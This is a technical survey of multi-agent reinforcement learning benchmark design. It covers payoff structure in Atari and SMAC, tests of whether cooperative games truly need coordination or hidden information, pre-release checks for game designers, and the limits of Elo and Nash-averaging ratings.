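Multiplayer games differ in more than their payoffs. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced the library of that name, also distinguishes games by the number of players, whether they move in turn or at once, and whether they have perfect information. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, add whether the players have the same role and whether they can undo harm. The table lists six axes that matter for a suite and where the Atari games fall on each.

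| Axis | What it changes for an agent | Multiplayer Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff structure | Whether to help the others, hinder them or do some of each | 19 competitive games, 4 mixed-sum, 1 cooperative |
| Number of players | Whether teams and alliances are possible | Two players in 16 ROMs, two or four in *Video Olympics*, four in *Warlords* |
| Symmetry of roles | Whether one way of playing suits every seat | *Hangman* and *Lost Luggage*, with unequal roles, left out |
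| Horizon | How long an action takes to affect the reward | Short in *Boxing*, very long in *Othello* and *Video Checkers* |
| Private information | Whether the agent has to work out what others know | Almost none, since all players see the same screen |
| Influence | Whether the others' actions affect the agent's reward | Strong in *Boxing*, weak in most modes of *Maze Craze* |

Some of this variety is less useful than it looks. The horizon in *Othello* is long partly because each move on the board takes many joystick steps. Some modes of *Maze Craze* hide part of the maze, but they hide it from both players, so neither has private information.

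Influence between players is one of the criteria because a game without it amounts to several single-player games on one screen. *Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019) defines a reward scheme as "isolated" if agent *i*'s return Rᵢ does not change when any other agent *j* changes its policy πⱼ, that is, if ∂Rᵢ/∂πⱼ = 0 for every *j* ≠ *i*. *Freeway* and *Blackjack* would fall into this class.

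In *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose estimating a game's complexity from how much the agents can observe, the numbers of states, actions and agents, and how rarely the agents receive rewards. These measures leave out payoff structure, so a suite could cover the full range of complexity and still contain only competitive games.

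A suite also needs games that differ on one axis and agree on the others. If an algorithm does well in *Boxing* and badly in *Warlords*, the cause may be the number of players, the chance of alliances or some other difference between the games. The newer *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. It tests models that take in images and text on ten games: three cooperative, four competitive and three mixed-sum. In all three mixed-sum games, players see everything, move at once and have symmetric roles, and chance plays a part. The suite therefore can't test how a model handles mixed-sum games with hidden information.

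### Turning *Pong* from a contest into a partnership

One way to vary payoffs alone is to keep the game and change its rewards, as Tampuu and colleagues did with two-player *Pong* in 2015. They chose *Pong* using three criteria. Two people had to play at the same time, which ruled out *Breakout*, where players take turns. DQN had to play the game above human level on its own, which ruled out *Wizard of Wor*, whose mazes were too hard for it. The game also had to be naturally competitive and easy to make cooperative through its rewards. *Pong* was also quick to learn and already supported by their code. Requiring a game that DQN had mastered made sense for a study of interaction, since failures were then less likely to come from poor paddle skills. Using the same requirement to build a suite would favour games that existing algorithms already play well.

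Each paddle had its own DQN, which saw the whole screen and treated the other player as part of the environment. The player who let the ball past always received −1, and the player who scored received ρ, which Tampuu and colleagues varied from 1 to −1.

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Left player's reward** | ρ | −1 |
| **Right player's reward** | −1 | ρ |

Every lost ball therefore changes the pair's total reward by ρ − 1. At ρ = 1 the total stays at zero and the game is competitive. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whoever misses, so the game is cooperative. Between these values the game is mixed-sum, because each lost ball lowers the total but each player would rather the other missed.

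The mixed-sum range has two parts, divided at ρ = 0. Two players who could rally forever would earn 0 each. If ρ is above 0, as in the game at ρ = 0.5, a player can do better by scoring against a partner who only wants to rally. But if two equally good players both try to score, each earns (ρ − 1)/2 per point on average, which is less than 0, so the game is a social dilemma. If ρ is 0 or below, as in the game at ρ = −0.5, no one can earn more than 0, so neither player has a reason to break up a perfect rally.

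Tampuu and colleagues trained a pair of agents for 12.5 million steps under each of nine values of ρ, then had each pair play ten test games. The table gives averages for seven of these values. Sixty frames make one second of play.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
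| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls, which makes it harder to return. The cooperative agents hit it straight across the screen. In some rallies both moved to the top edge and passed the ball back and forth along a horizontal line, apparently without end. This position protected them from their own occasional random actions, which can move a paddle at the edge in only one direction. Some rallies lasted very long and others ended early, so the spread between test games at ρ = −1 was 543 hits, almost as large as the average.

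As the rewards predict, agents delayed serving whenever ρ was 0 or below, waiting about as long as a serve takes with random button presses (a little over 400 frames) or longer. Rallies were slower to change. At ρ = −0.5, two perfect players would have rallied forever, but the agents managed about six hits per point. One likely reason is that they made mistakes, and players who expect someone to miss eventually would still prefer that the other player did. Tampuu and colleagues also suspect DQN's known tendency to overestimate future rewards, and expect that a more accurate algorithm would cooperate at higher values of ρ. The ten test games show how much one trained pair varied from game to game, but not how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

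The experiment is more than ten years old and is weak evidence of what agents can do now. It still shows that a game's class depends on its rewards, because the same screen, controls and physics gave a competitive game, a cooperative one and several mixed-sum ones. Changing the rewards can also create loopholes. In cooperative *Pong*, an agent that never serves gets a perfect return of 0 without any teamwork. Terry and colleagues later had to penalise similar stalling in *Tennis*.

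Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used the same method in *Pong*, with +1 for scoring and −2 for conceding. Halving both numbers gives ρ = 0.5, which makes their game one of the social dilemmas. They trained 18 pairs of agents on their own rewards and 18 on the sum of both players' rewards. The selfish agents averaged −7 against each other, while those trained on the sum cooperated by hitting the ball gently back and forth and averaged −1. Against a selfish agent, however, a cooperative one scored 18 points less than another selfish agent would have, so the trained agents' payoffs also form a social dilemma.

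Song and colleagues turned the method into a general tool, Arena, which has 35 games and lets researchers choose the reward scheme for each group of agents. In one example, four robot ants first earn rewards for learning to walk, and pairs of ants then share a reward for pushing a box. A suite also needs different games, because changing the rewards leaves the rest of a game the same. Cooperative *Pong*, for example, still has two players with equal roles and a shared screen.

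### One class in depth or several together

Some researchers prefer to cover one class of game well. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), who built the *FightLadder* suite of competitive fighting games, argue that researchers should solve two-player zero-sum games before moving on to harder kinds of interaction. Optimal play is clearly defined in two-player zero-sum games, but its definition is disputed for general mixed-sum games. They also found that existing methods still struggled in the zero-sum case when agents learned from images without human examples.

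Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) gave an earlier argument for separation in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* They complained that papers mixed several research goals, which made results hard to compare. Designing a team of agents that one organisation controls requires a different measure of success from designing an agent that must earn a high reward among strangers. A suite with one class of game can use a single measure throughout.

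A specialised suite can also include more games of its type. *Entombed* provides the only cooperative game in the Atari suite. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), which covers only cooperative tasks, reports that the algorithm COMA was among the weakest overall but competitive in *Entombed*. A researcher who tested cooperation only with the Atari games could have mistaken COMA for a strong method.

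The argument for including several kinds of game is that success in one kind is weak evidence of success in another. Hughes and colleagues note that in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can in principle play an optimal strategy without adapting to its opponent. That makes the game easy to score, but it doesn't test the ability to adjust to different partners, which most other multiplayer games require. Leibo and colleagues found that three learning algorithms performed about equally in mixed-sum games, but one of them, V-MPO, did better than the other two in competitive games. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to predict other players' next moves. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, had the highest average of 15 models, with 46.6% correct, but it scored 25.8% in *Pong*, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

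An algorithm meant only for duels needn't be good at teamwork, so these results don't refute the case for specialised suites. But they are a reason not to call it a general multi-agent algorithm just because it does well in duels. Shoham and colleagues themselves recommended testing algorithms on a broad range of games, even while asking researchers to keep their goals distinct. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) presents a suite of mixed-sum environments and suggests combining it with a cooperative suite, so that researchers get breadth from several specialised suites.

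A single average over all the games would be misleading, whether they come from one suite or several. In the Atari suite, an algorithm could come last in every mixed-sum and cooperative game and still win 19 of the 24 games. Reporting a separate result for each class avoids this, but the Atari suite has only one cooperative game, so its result for cooperation would be very uncertain.

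## Does a cooperative game require cooperation?

The players of a cooperative game share one reward, but they may not need to work together to earn it. Some games that look very demanding require neither teamwork nor observation.

Take a small invented game. Two agents stand in separate rooms and cannot see each other. Each room has a lever, and a door opens only if the agents pull both levers at the same step. If one of them pulls alone, the levers jam and the team earns nothing. Agent 1's lever is two squares to its right, and agent 2's is four squares to its right. The game seems to call for careful coordination, because agent 1 has to wait for a partner it cannot see. Yet two fixed lists of actions solve it:

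- Agent 1: right, right, wait, wait, pull.
- Agent 2: right, right, right, right, pull.

In any cooperative game where chance affects neither the starting position nor the results of actions, agents can earn the best team's return by replaying its actions, regardless of what they can see. For example, two agents can each follow a fixed list of actions in which both pull at the fifth step. They can find these lists by chance during training, and afterwards they need to know only which step it is. Such open-loop policies are like the memorised joystick sequences that beat DQN in some single-player Atari games.

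Now suppose agent 2 starts at random either four squares to the left or four squares to the right of its lever. Its fixed list fails half the time, so it has to look for the lever. But agent 1 can keep replaying its own list, and neither agent needs information that only the other has.

Agent 1's room could have two levers, only one of which works, with the colour of a lamp in agent 2's room showing which. Without knowing the colour, agent 1 picks the wrong lever half the time. If agent 1 can watch agent 2 through a window, the pair can agree on a signal during training, such as agent 2 waiting one step before setting off whenever the lamp is red. Agent 1 then acts on something that only agent 2 could see, which is a much stronger kind of cooperation than pulling levers at the same moment.

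### Winning *StarCraft* battles by the clock

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, is the best-known suite for cooperative learning, and it turned out to resemble the game without the lamp. It consists of small battles from *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players command armies. Each agent controls one unit and sees only the area around it. The team wins by destroying the enemy army before time runs out, and its score is the share of battles it wins. The suite is meant to test whether separate agents can learn to coordinate, and its 14 maps differ in terrain and armies. On one map, six units have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 attackers cannot surround them.

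By 2022 the best algorithms won almost every battle on most of the maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this success depended on what the agents saw. They used two leading algorithms: MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and QMIX, which combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team. Both use centralised training with decentralised execution, meaning that the learning program sees the whole battle during training, but the trained agents act on their own observations.

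Ellis and colleagues trained ordinary, closed-loop agents, which received their usual observations and the time step. They also trained open-loop agents, which received only the time step and their own identity. On four maps, the open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as the ones that could see. On others, such as eight marines against nine, they did clearly worse but still won often. Against 64 small, fast attackers, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX did well. Neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy on only four maps:

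- five marines against six;
- six hydralisks against eight zealots;
- three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots;
- six zealots in the corridor against 24 zerglings.

Averaged over all the maps, the open-loop agents did significantly worse, so the observations were useful. But they were much less necessary than they should be in a test of coordination under partial observability. These algorithms are now several years old, but the result still holds because better training could only add to the maps that agents can win without observations.

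The open-loop agents did receive some information about the battle, which weakens the result somewhat. According to their appendix, Ellis and colleagues gave these agents SMAC's list of the actions each agent can currently take, which includes an attack only when the target is in range. An agent could therefore react crudely to the battle by following a fixed route and firing whenever the list allowed it. The experiment shows that agents could do without nearly all of their observations on many maps, but not quite that they could win by replaying a fixed sequence of actions.

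The enemy's behaviour helps to explain why so little was enough. The SMAC paper says the game's built-in AI controls the enemy units, using handcrafted rules. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight imitation of the suite, questions this. In its tests on three maps, agents acted at random with a fixed random seed while the AI's difficulty setting varied. The rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place at every setting. After a further test with the AI player removed, the paper concludes that the AI had never given the enemy units any orders. The units follow a single command in the map file, which sends them towards a fixed point, usually the agents' starting position, attacking on the way. Battles on a map differ little because the armies, their starting positions and the enemy's behaviour stay the same.

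Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the value estimates of trained QMIX teams depend on the observations. They recorded thousands of battles, blanked out parts of the observations, and trained a new network to predict the teams' value estimates from the rest. Even with everything blanked out except the time step, the network's typical error peaked at only about 15% of the average value and was 5 to 10% for most of a battle. The error was largest for five marines against six, one of the four maps where open-loop agents failed.

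This is weaker evidence than the open-loop agents provide. A well-trained team's battles tend to follow the same course, so elapsed time is a good predictor of how well a battle is going. But it may not help much in choosing the next action, since an agent can know that its team is winning without knowing which enemy to shoot.

### When hidden information matters

Adding chance to a game forces agents to use their observations, but it does not make them need one another. Ellis and colleagues therefore also require what they call meaningful partial observability. One agent must observe something relevant to what another agent should do, now or later, that the other agent does not know and cannot infer from its own observations. The lamp meets this condition. Agent 2's random starting side does not, because agent 1 has no use for it. Facts that no agent can discover do not count either.

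By this standard, SMAC has very little hidden information. Units see farther than they can shoot and start close together, so teammates see much the same things. An agent can walk up to any enemy it sees and fire without information from its teammates.

Dec-Tiger, a classic test problem, shows how much a team can gain by using its agents' private information. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen, which loses the team one point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Each agent hears separately, so they may disagree. If both open the safe door, the team earns 20 points, and if both open the tiger's door, it loses 50. If they open different doors, it loses 100. Over four steps, agents that ignore what they hear can do no better than listen every time, for a return of −8. The best possible pair of policies averages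 4.8.

Phan, Ritz and colleagues trained several standard algorithms on this problem, 50 times each, in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023). The algorithms settled on opening the same door at once, whatever the agents heard, and averaged about −15, worse than never opening a door. The algorithms had learned from the tiger's true position during training, so they estimated each door's value as if the agents would know what was behind it.

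### Two ways to repair SMAC

SMACv2, a suite by Ellis and colleagues, makes three changes to SMAC. Before each battle, the program draws a new team, picking each unit from three types with fixed probabilities. It also draws new starting positions, with either the armies facing each other in mirror image or the agents in the middle and enemies along the four diagonals. Finally, each unit type has its true sight and attack ranges from *StarCraft II* instead of the same ranges as every other type. Ellis and colleagues kept a minimum attack range of 2 because attacking with short-range units is too difficult otherwise.

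Open-loop agents then failed to learn a good policy on any map. Predicting a team's value estimates from the clock also became harder. Ellis and colleagues measured how much error blanking everything out added to the predictions, beyond the error present with nothing blanked out. It added at most 7% of the average value on the old maps they tested, and at least 12% on the new ones. Agents that could see had roughly even win rates when the armies were equal and did very poorly when 20 units faced 23.

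These results show that agents in SMACv2 have to use their observations, but not that they need information from their teammates. Ellis and colleagues built a separate test for that, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to see an enemy sees it normally, and each of the other agents has a probability *p* of ever being able to see it. At the recommended setting, *p* = 0, only the first agent can. Six agents fight five enemies, and the agents no longer receive the list of available actions.

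With *p* = 1, where nothing extra is hidden, the trained teams won nearly every battle in some cases. With *p* = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and *p* = 0.5 was hardly better. When the agents still had the list of available actions, *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 gave similar results, which is another sign that they had relied heavily on that list.

The gap between *p* = 1 and *p* = 0 shows that the hidden information is valuable, but not that a team can recover any of it. Agents have no channel for messages, so they would have to signal through their movements or choice of target, and no one has demonstrated how much a team could convey this way. Cooperation may be unable to close part of the gap. A suite designer would want to estimate how large that part is, for instance by hand-coding a team that signals.

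The hiding is also artificial, because an enemy can stand right in front of a unit that will never see it. *Two-Bridge* (2026), which introduces a newer set of *StarCraft II* maps, makes this criticism and argues that partial observability should come from distance on the map. That would be more natural, but researchers could no longer change what agents see without changing the rest of the game.

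Neither change affects the fixed enemy. According to *HLSMAC* (2025), the SMAC-Hard suite addresses this by letting researchers edit the opponent's strategy, choosing opponents at random and testing agents against opponents they have not trained on. This is meant to detect teams that have learned the weaknesses of one script.

Phan and colleagues instead kept SMAC's old maps and added noise to them. In their version, MessySMAC, the measurements an agent receives are negated with a probability of 15%, and the units take ten random steps before each battle officially begins, while the enemy can already attack. Because the maps are the old ones, researchers can raise the noise gradually and see how an algorithm's win rate falls, which SMACv2 does not allow.

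Agents may easily detect some of this noise. A unit cannot have negative health, so an agent can learn to recognise such a reading as an error, whereas a reversed position can look normal. The evidence that MessySMAC defeats open-loop play is mainly a plot of the agents' first observations, which are harder to tell apart than in SMAC. Training agents that observe only the timestep would test this more directly.

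Phan and colleagues introduced MessySMAC together with AERIAL, a learning algorithm designed for noisy, decentralised observations. AERIAL did best on all six maps they tested, while MAPPO made notable progress on only one. AERIAL also came closest to the optimum in Dec-Tiger, a much older problem devised by others, so its advantage is not just a product of the new suite. Still, Bellemare and colleagues chose games made by outsiders to avoid having researchers test their algorithms on benchmarks they had designed themselves.

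### Agents that make each other predictable

Random starts and noise remove the regularity that comes from the game, but agents that learn together can also create their own. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows this with a game in which each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours, so it appears to need a good model of its teammates.

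Blind agents, which received no observations, not even the clock, did almost as well as agents that could see. They averaged 8.9 and 9.2 with two kinds of network, compared with 10.0 and 9.6 for the sighted agents. The agents had settled on predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that cycled through the actions, every kind of team, blind or sighted, fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. The researchers then trained new agents with the cycling programs from the start. These programs began each episode at a random point in their cycle, so no fixed habit could match them. Agents with memory learned to predict the programs, while blind agents failed.

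The networks could therefore use their observations but did not need to in the original game. The same researchers found that blind agents also earned respectable returns in some tasks of MABrax, a suite in which each agent controls part of one robot's body.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group examined 37 scenarios from seven suites. They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, a version in which each agent learns independently. For each algorithm, they compared recurrent agents, which carry a memory from step to step, with reactive agents, which respond only to the current observation.

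For each of ten random seeds, they subtracted the reactive agents' return from that of the agents with memory, using the same algorithm and scenario. They then checked whether memory gave a reliable advantage with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and tests whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. They counted memory as useful only if the agents' actions also depended measurably on their history.

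They added several measures from information theory to find out how the agents' choices hang together. One of them, private information flow, concerns what a teammate knows. For agents *i* and *j* it is

PIF(*i* → *j*) = I(*hᵢ*, *oᵢ* ; *aⱼ* | *hⱼ*, *oⱼ*),

where *h* is an agent's past observations and actions, *o* its present observation and *a* its action. The expression I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that X tells us about Y when we already know Z. So the measure gives the extra help that agent *i*'s record provides in predicting agent *j*'s action, for someone who already has *j*'s own record. Tessera and colleagues divide it by the uncertainty that remains about *aⱼ* once *j*'s record is known, which turns it into a share between 0 and 1. Two other measures capture whether teammates' simultaneous actions go together more than their current observations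 explain, and whether one agent's past helps to predict another's next action.

Estimates of these measures from a limited sample can be above zero even when the true value is zero. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, which destroys any real connection between the agents, and recalculated the measures. They counted a measure as present if it was higher than the average of the shuffled versions. The table shows the number of scenarios in which each measure was present.

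| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raised the return | Teammate's information helped predict actions | Simultaneous actions went together | Past actions of one agent predicted another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, old SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
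| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

SMAX is a fast imitation of SMAC, and Overcooked is a game in which two cooks make soup together. Memory helped in only 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%), although all of them belong to suites that researchers use to study cooperation. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario passed every test. In one MPE scenario, a speaker sees the goal but cannot move, and a listener can move but learns about the goal only through a narrow message channel. This scenario is similar to the game with the lamp, and it is the one in MPE where memory gave the largest advantage.

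The two redesigned suites gave contrasting results. OvercookedV2 deliberately hides information from the players, who both see everything in the original Overcooked. The share of layouts with private information flow rose from 20% to 82%, which Tessera and colleagues take as confirmation that the measure works. The SMACv2-style maps did not improve on the old ones. Two of the three had private information flow, the same proportion as six of the nine old maps. But those three maps are the standard battles with 5, 10 and 20 units, which Ellis and colleagues had changed mainly to add chance. They had built the extended partial observability challenge to create private information, and the audit did not include it. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether their attempt succeeded, and three maps would be a small sample in any case.

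### What the probes can miss

Private information flow, measured as I(X ; Y | Z), is in theory exactly zero for any team whose agents act separately. Each agent chooses its action from its own record and any random choices of its own, so once that record is completely known, a teammate's record adds no information about the action. This is true even of a team that has solved the game with the lamp, because agent 1's own record already contains agent 2's delay by the time agent 1 chooses a lever. Positive values must come from approximating the records and estimating the quantity from samples.

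The estimates may still reflect something real, such as a close link between what one agent sees and what the other does, as the contrast between the two versions of Overcooked suggests. But the measure also flagged one of the five original Overcooked layouts, where neither player has information the other lacks. It is safer to treat a positive result as a reason to look more closely than as proof that agents need each other's information.

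The rule for counting a result is also lenient, because a quantity no different from its shuffled baseline would still land above the average about half the time. Tessera and colleagues also took the highest value over all agents and all four combinations of algorithm and network, to avoid overlooking a property that any agent showed. This makes their negative findings more convincing than their positive ones.

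The memory test avoids these problems, but a recurrent network may do better than a reactive one only because it can count steps. In the lever game without the lamp, agent 1 reaches its lever and sees the same thing at the third, fourth and fifth steps. A reactive agent cannot tell when to pull, while one with memory can count to five. Memory would therefore raise the return even though two fixed lists of actions solve the game. This may partly explain why memory helped on all nine old SMAC maps in the audit, though open-loop agents had done well on many maps in SMAC itself. Giving the reactive agents a clock would settle the question.

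The test can also miss a real need for memory. In the card game Hanabi, players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and have to infer what they hold from a limited number of clues. Although the game clearly depends on private information, agents with memory did not do significantly better than agents without it, and the measure of private information flow detected none. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms, which they think used memory poorly in this game. Their 2025 paper also suggests that the agents had less to remember because they could see the whole discard pile. The audit's results fit either explanation.

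Every measure in the audit describes what particular agents learned, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge. This can be far from what the game rewards. In Dec-Tiger, the standard algorithms ignored observations that the best policy depends on. Tessera and colleagues also found that in one of the original Overcooked layouts, agents with memory scored 220 points less than reactive ones. An agent can always ignore its memory, so a deficit that large suggests a training problem, which could also hide a benefit of memory elsewhere.

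### Good scores without teamwork

In some cooperative games, one player can do all the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) compared two Overcooked kitchens. In the first, neither cook can finish a soup alone. In the second, one cook can do everything, but two can save effort by passing onions across a counter. The researchers counted how often one player's action made the other's possible and led to a finished soup, such as when one put down an onion that the other then cooked.

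One study paired four kinds of trained agent with human players in two kitchens. In the kitchen that required cooperation, the score correlated strongly with the number of useful hand-overs (0.81). In the other kitchen the correlation was 0.19. Two kinds of agent each scored 120 there when playing with copies of themselves, but one pair made about ten useful hand-overs and the other fewer than two. The study had only a few dozen participants and two kitchens, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but how well the score reflected teamwork depended on the kitchen's design.

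Even in a game that needs coordination, the return may depend on it only weakly. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a game in which agents choose tasks spread over a map. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. The paper compares pairs of learning methods in nine versions of the game. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two methods' returns differed by no more than 1%. In 38 of those, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's.

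They then trained three of the methods again with a penalty for clashing. Clashes became 4% to 22% less frequent, but the return from the tasks themselves changed by less than 0.4%. Cardei and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure coordination separately from the return. A designer can also conclude that the game hardly rewards teams for avoiding clashes, so algorithms that coordinate better will not stand out in it.

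Counting interactions can also mislead. In a simulated warehouse, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked one another, while IPPO's did so about 14 times as often. But the MAPPO team made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for the IPPO team, and robots that do almost nothing rarely block one another.

### Checks to run before release

These cases suggest six checks that a designer can run on a cooperative game before publishing it.

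| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clock only | Train agents that receive the time step and their identity, with no list of available actions | They score nearly as well as agents that can see |
| Idle partner | Make one agent do nothing and train the rest of the team | The score hardly drops |
| Memory | Train agents with and without memory in matched runs, and give both a clock | Memory brings no gain |
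| Shared view | Let every agent see what its teammates see | The score hardly rises |
| Changed behaviour | Test the trained team against scripted characters that behave differently from those in training | The score collapses |
| Interactions | Count hand-overs, clashes and lost turns alongside the return | Teams that coordinate very differently earn the same |

The clock-only and idle-partner checks come first because either can disqualify a game. If a team succeeds under either restriction, the game can be won that way. Failure is weaker evidence, because a better algorithm might have succeeded, so a designer should try at least two algorithms before concluding that a game passes.

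Not every game has to pass every check. A game about timing may need no memory, and a game about movement may need no hidden information. A failed check matters when it contradicts what the designer says the game tests. A game meant to test whether agents can pool private information has to pass the shared-view check, and its designer should also show that a team can close some of the gap. The designer could do this with a hand-written team that signals, or with an exact solution of a small version, like the one that gives 4.8 as the best return in Dec-Tiger.

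Papers should publish the scores of the clock-only and idle-partner teams next to those of the ordinary agents. A win rate of 70% is impressive if agents that see nothing win 5% of the time, but much less so if they win 60%.

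## How should agents be ranked in competitive games?

When two players have opposed interests, a good policy is one that no opponent can beat by much. Littman tested for this in his toy soccer game by training a challenger against each finished policy. That takes far more computation than playing a few hundred matches, so researchers often use simpler tests. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the possible tests are matches against a random player, matches against the game's built-in computer player, a tournament among the trained agents, and matches against an opponent trained to beat the agent being tested. Human players are a further check on all of these.

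### Fixed opponents

Beating a random player proves little, as the Atari baselines showed. Built-in players are usually stronger, and testers can often adjust their difficulty. *Street Fighter II*, one of the retro games in the FightLadder suite, has eight difficulty levels. But a scripted player follows fixed patterns, and an agent can learn to exploit them without learning to fight well in general.

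Li and colleagues, who built FightLadder, used PPO to train an agent against the hardest built-in version of the character Ryu. They then froze this agent and trained a second PPO agent against it until the second agent stopped improving. The second agent won about 99% of their matches.

Fixed opponents are still useful as reference points because they stay the same from one paper to the next. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a platform on which language models play one another. They also matched the models against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable skill, to estimate the models' positions on an established scale for chess engines. They warn that these estimates are less reliable for models outside the range of the Stockfish levels.

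### Elo ratings

With many agents to compare, researchers usually run a round-robin, in which every agent plays every other, and turn the results into ratings. The best-known system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players *i* and *j* have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

Two players with the same Elo rating each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points raises the chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change them. For the same reason, a rating of 1,500 in one pool of players can't be compared with 1,500 in another.

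After each match, the update is rᵢ ← rᵢ + k(S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the formula's predicted chance of winning, and k is a constant, commonly 16 or 32. With k = 32, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat.

Frozen agents don't change between matches, so researchers can also fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proves that Elo ratings settle exactly when each agent's expected total of wins matches its actual total. Agents with the same totals therefore get the same ratings, even if they beat different opponents.

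### Why one rating can mislead

Suppose three agents play rock, paper, scissors. One nearly always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, and the favourite wins 99% of the games in each pairing. Each agent wins half its games overall, so all three get the same Elo rating. The Elo formula then wrongly gives each agent a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, and more matches would not correct the error.

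If we add a second scissors agent that plays exactly like the first, so that each wins half its games against the other, rock has two opponents it nearly always beats and paper has two it nearly always loses to. The table shows the ratings when every pair plays equally often, with the average set to zero.

| Agent | Elo, three agents | Elo, with a second scissors agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +90 |
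| Paper | 0 | −90 |
| Scissors (each) | 0 | 0 |

The 180-point gap implies that rock has a 74% chance of beating paper, although it wins only 1% of those games. No agent has changed its play. Someone could make rock look good just by entering more copies of scissors, and the same thing happens by accident when a laboratory submits several versions of one agent.

Cycles also occur among strong agents. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for a version of AlphaGo relying on its value network, another relying on its policy network, and an older Go program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these and other programs wrongly favoured the policy version over the value version, with a 59% chance of winning, and the value version over Zen, with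 a 58% chance.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give a test for whether a single rating per agent is enough. The test uses the log-odds of each pairing, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability that the first agent beats the second. The log-odds are 0 for an even match and 4.6 for a 99% favourite. Elo ratings can reproduce the results only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of three agents. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with 99% probability, they sum to 13.8.

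### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

To correct for duplicate agents in the pool, they propose Nash averaging, which replaces the plain average over opponents with a weighted one. The weights come from a zero-sum game in which two managers each pick an agent from the pool, possibly at random, and a manager's payoff is the log-odds that their agent wins. At equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing the probabilities of picking each agent. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds of beating opponents drawn with these probabilities.

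With one agent each for rock, paper and scissors, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third, and every Nash average is zero. If a second scissors agent is added, the two scissors agents get a sixth each, and every average is still zero. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every agent is scored by its result against that agent.

Nash average ratings can jump when results barely change. Suppose X beats Y in 82% of games, Y beats Z in 82%, and X and Z are almost even. If Z wins slightly more than half its games against X, the three form a cycle and all have a Nash average of 0. If X wins slightly more than half, it beats both of the others and the average puts all its weight on X. Y's rating then falls to −1.5, the log-odds of its 18% chance against X. A handful of games between X and Z can therefore determine Y's rating. Papers that use this method should report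 how much resampling the matches changes the ratings.

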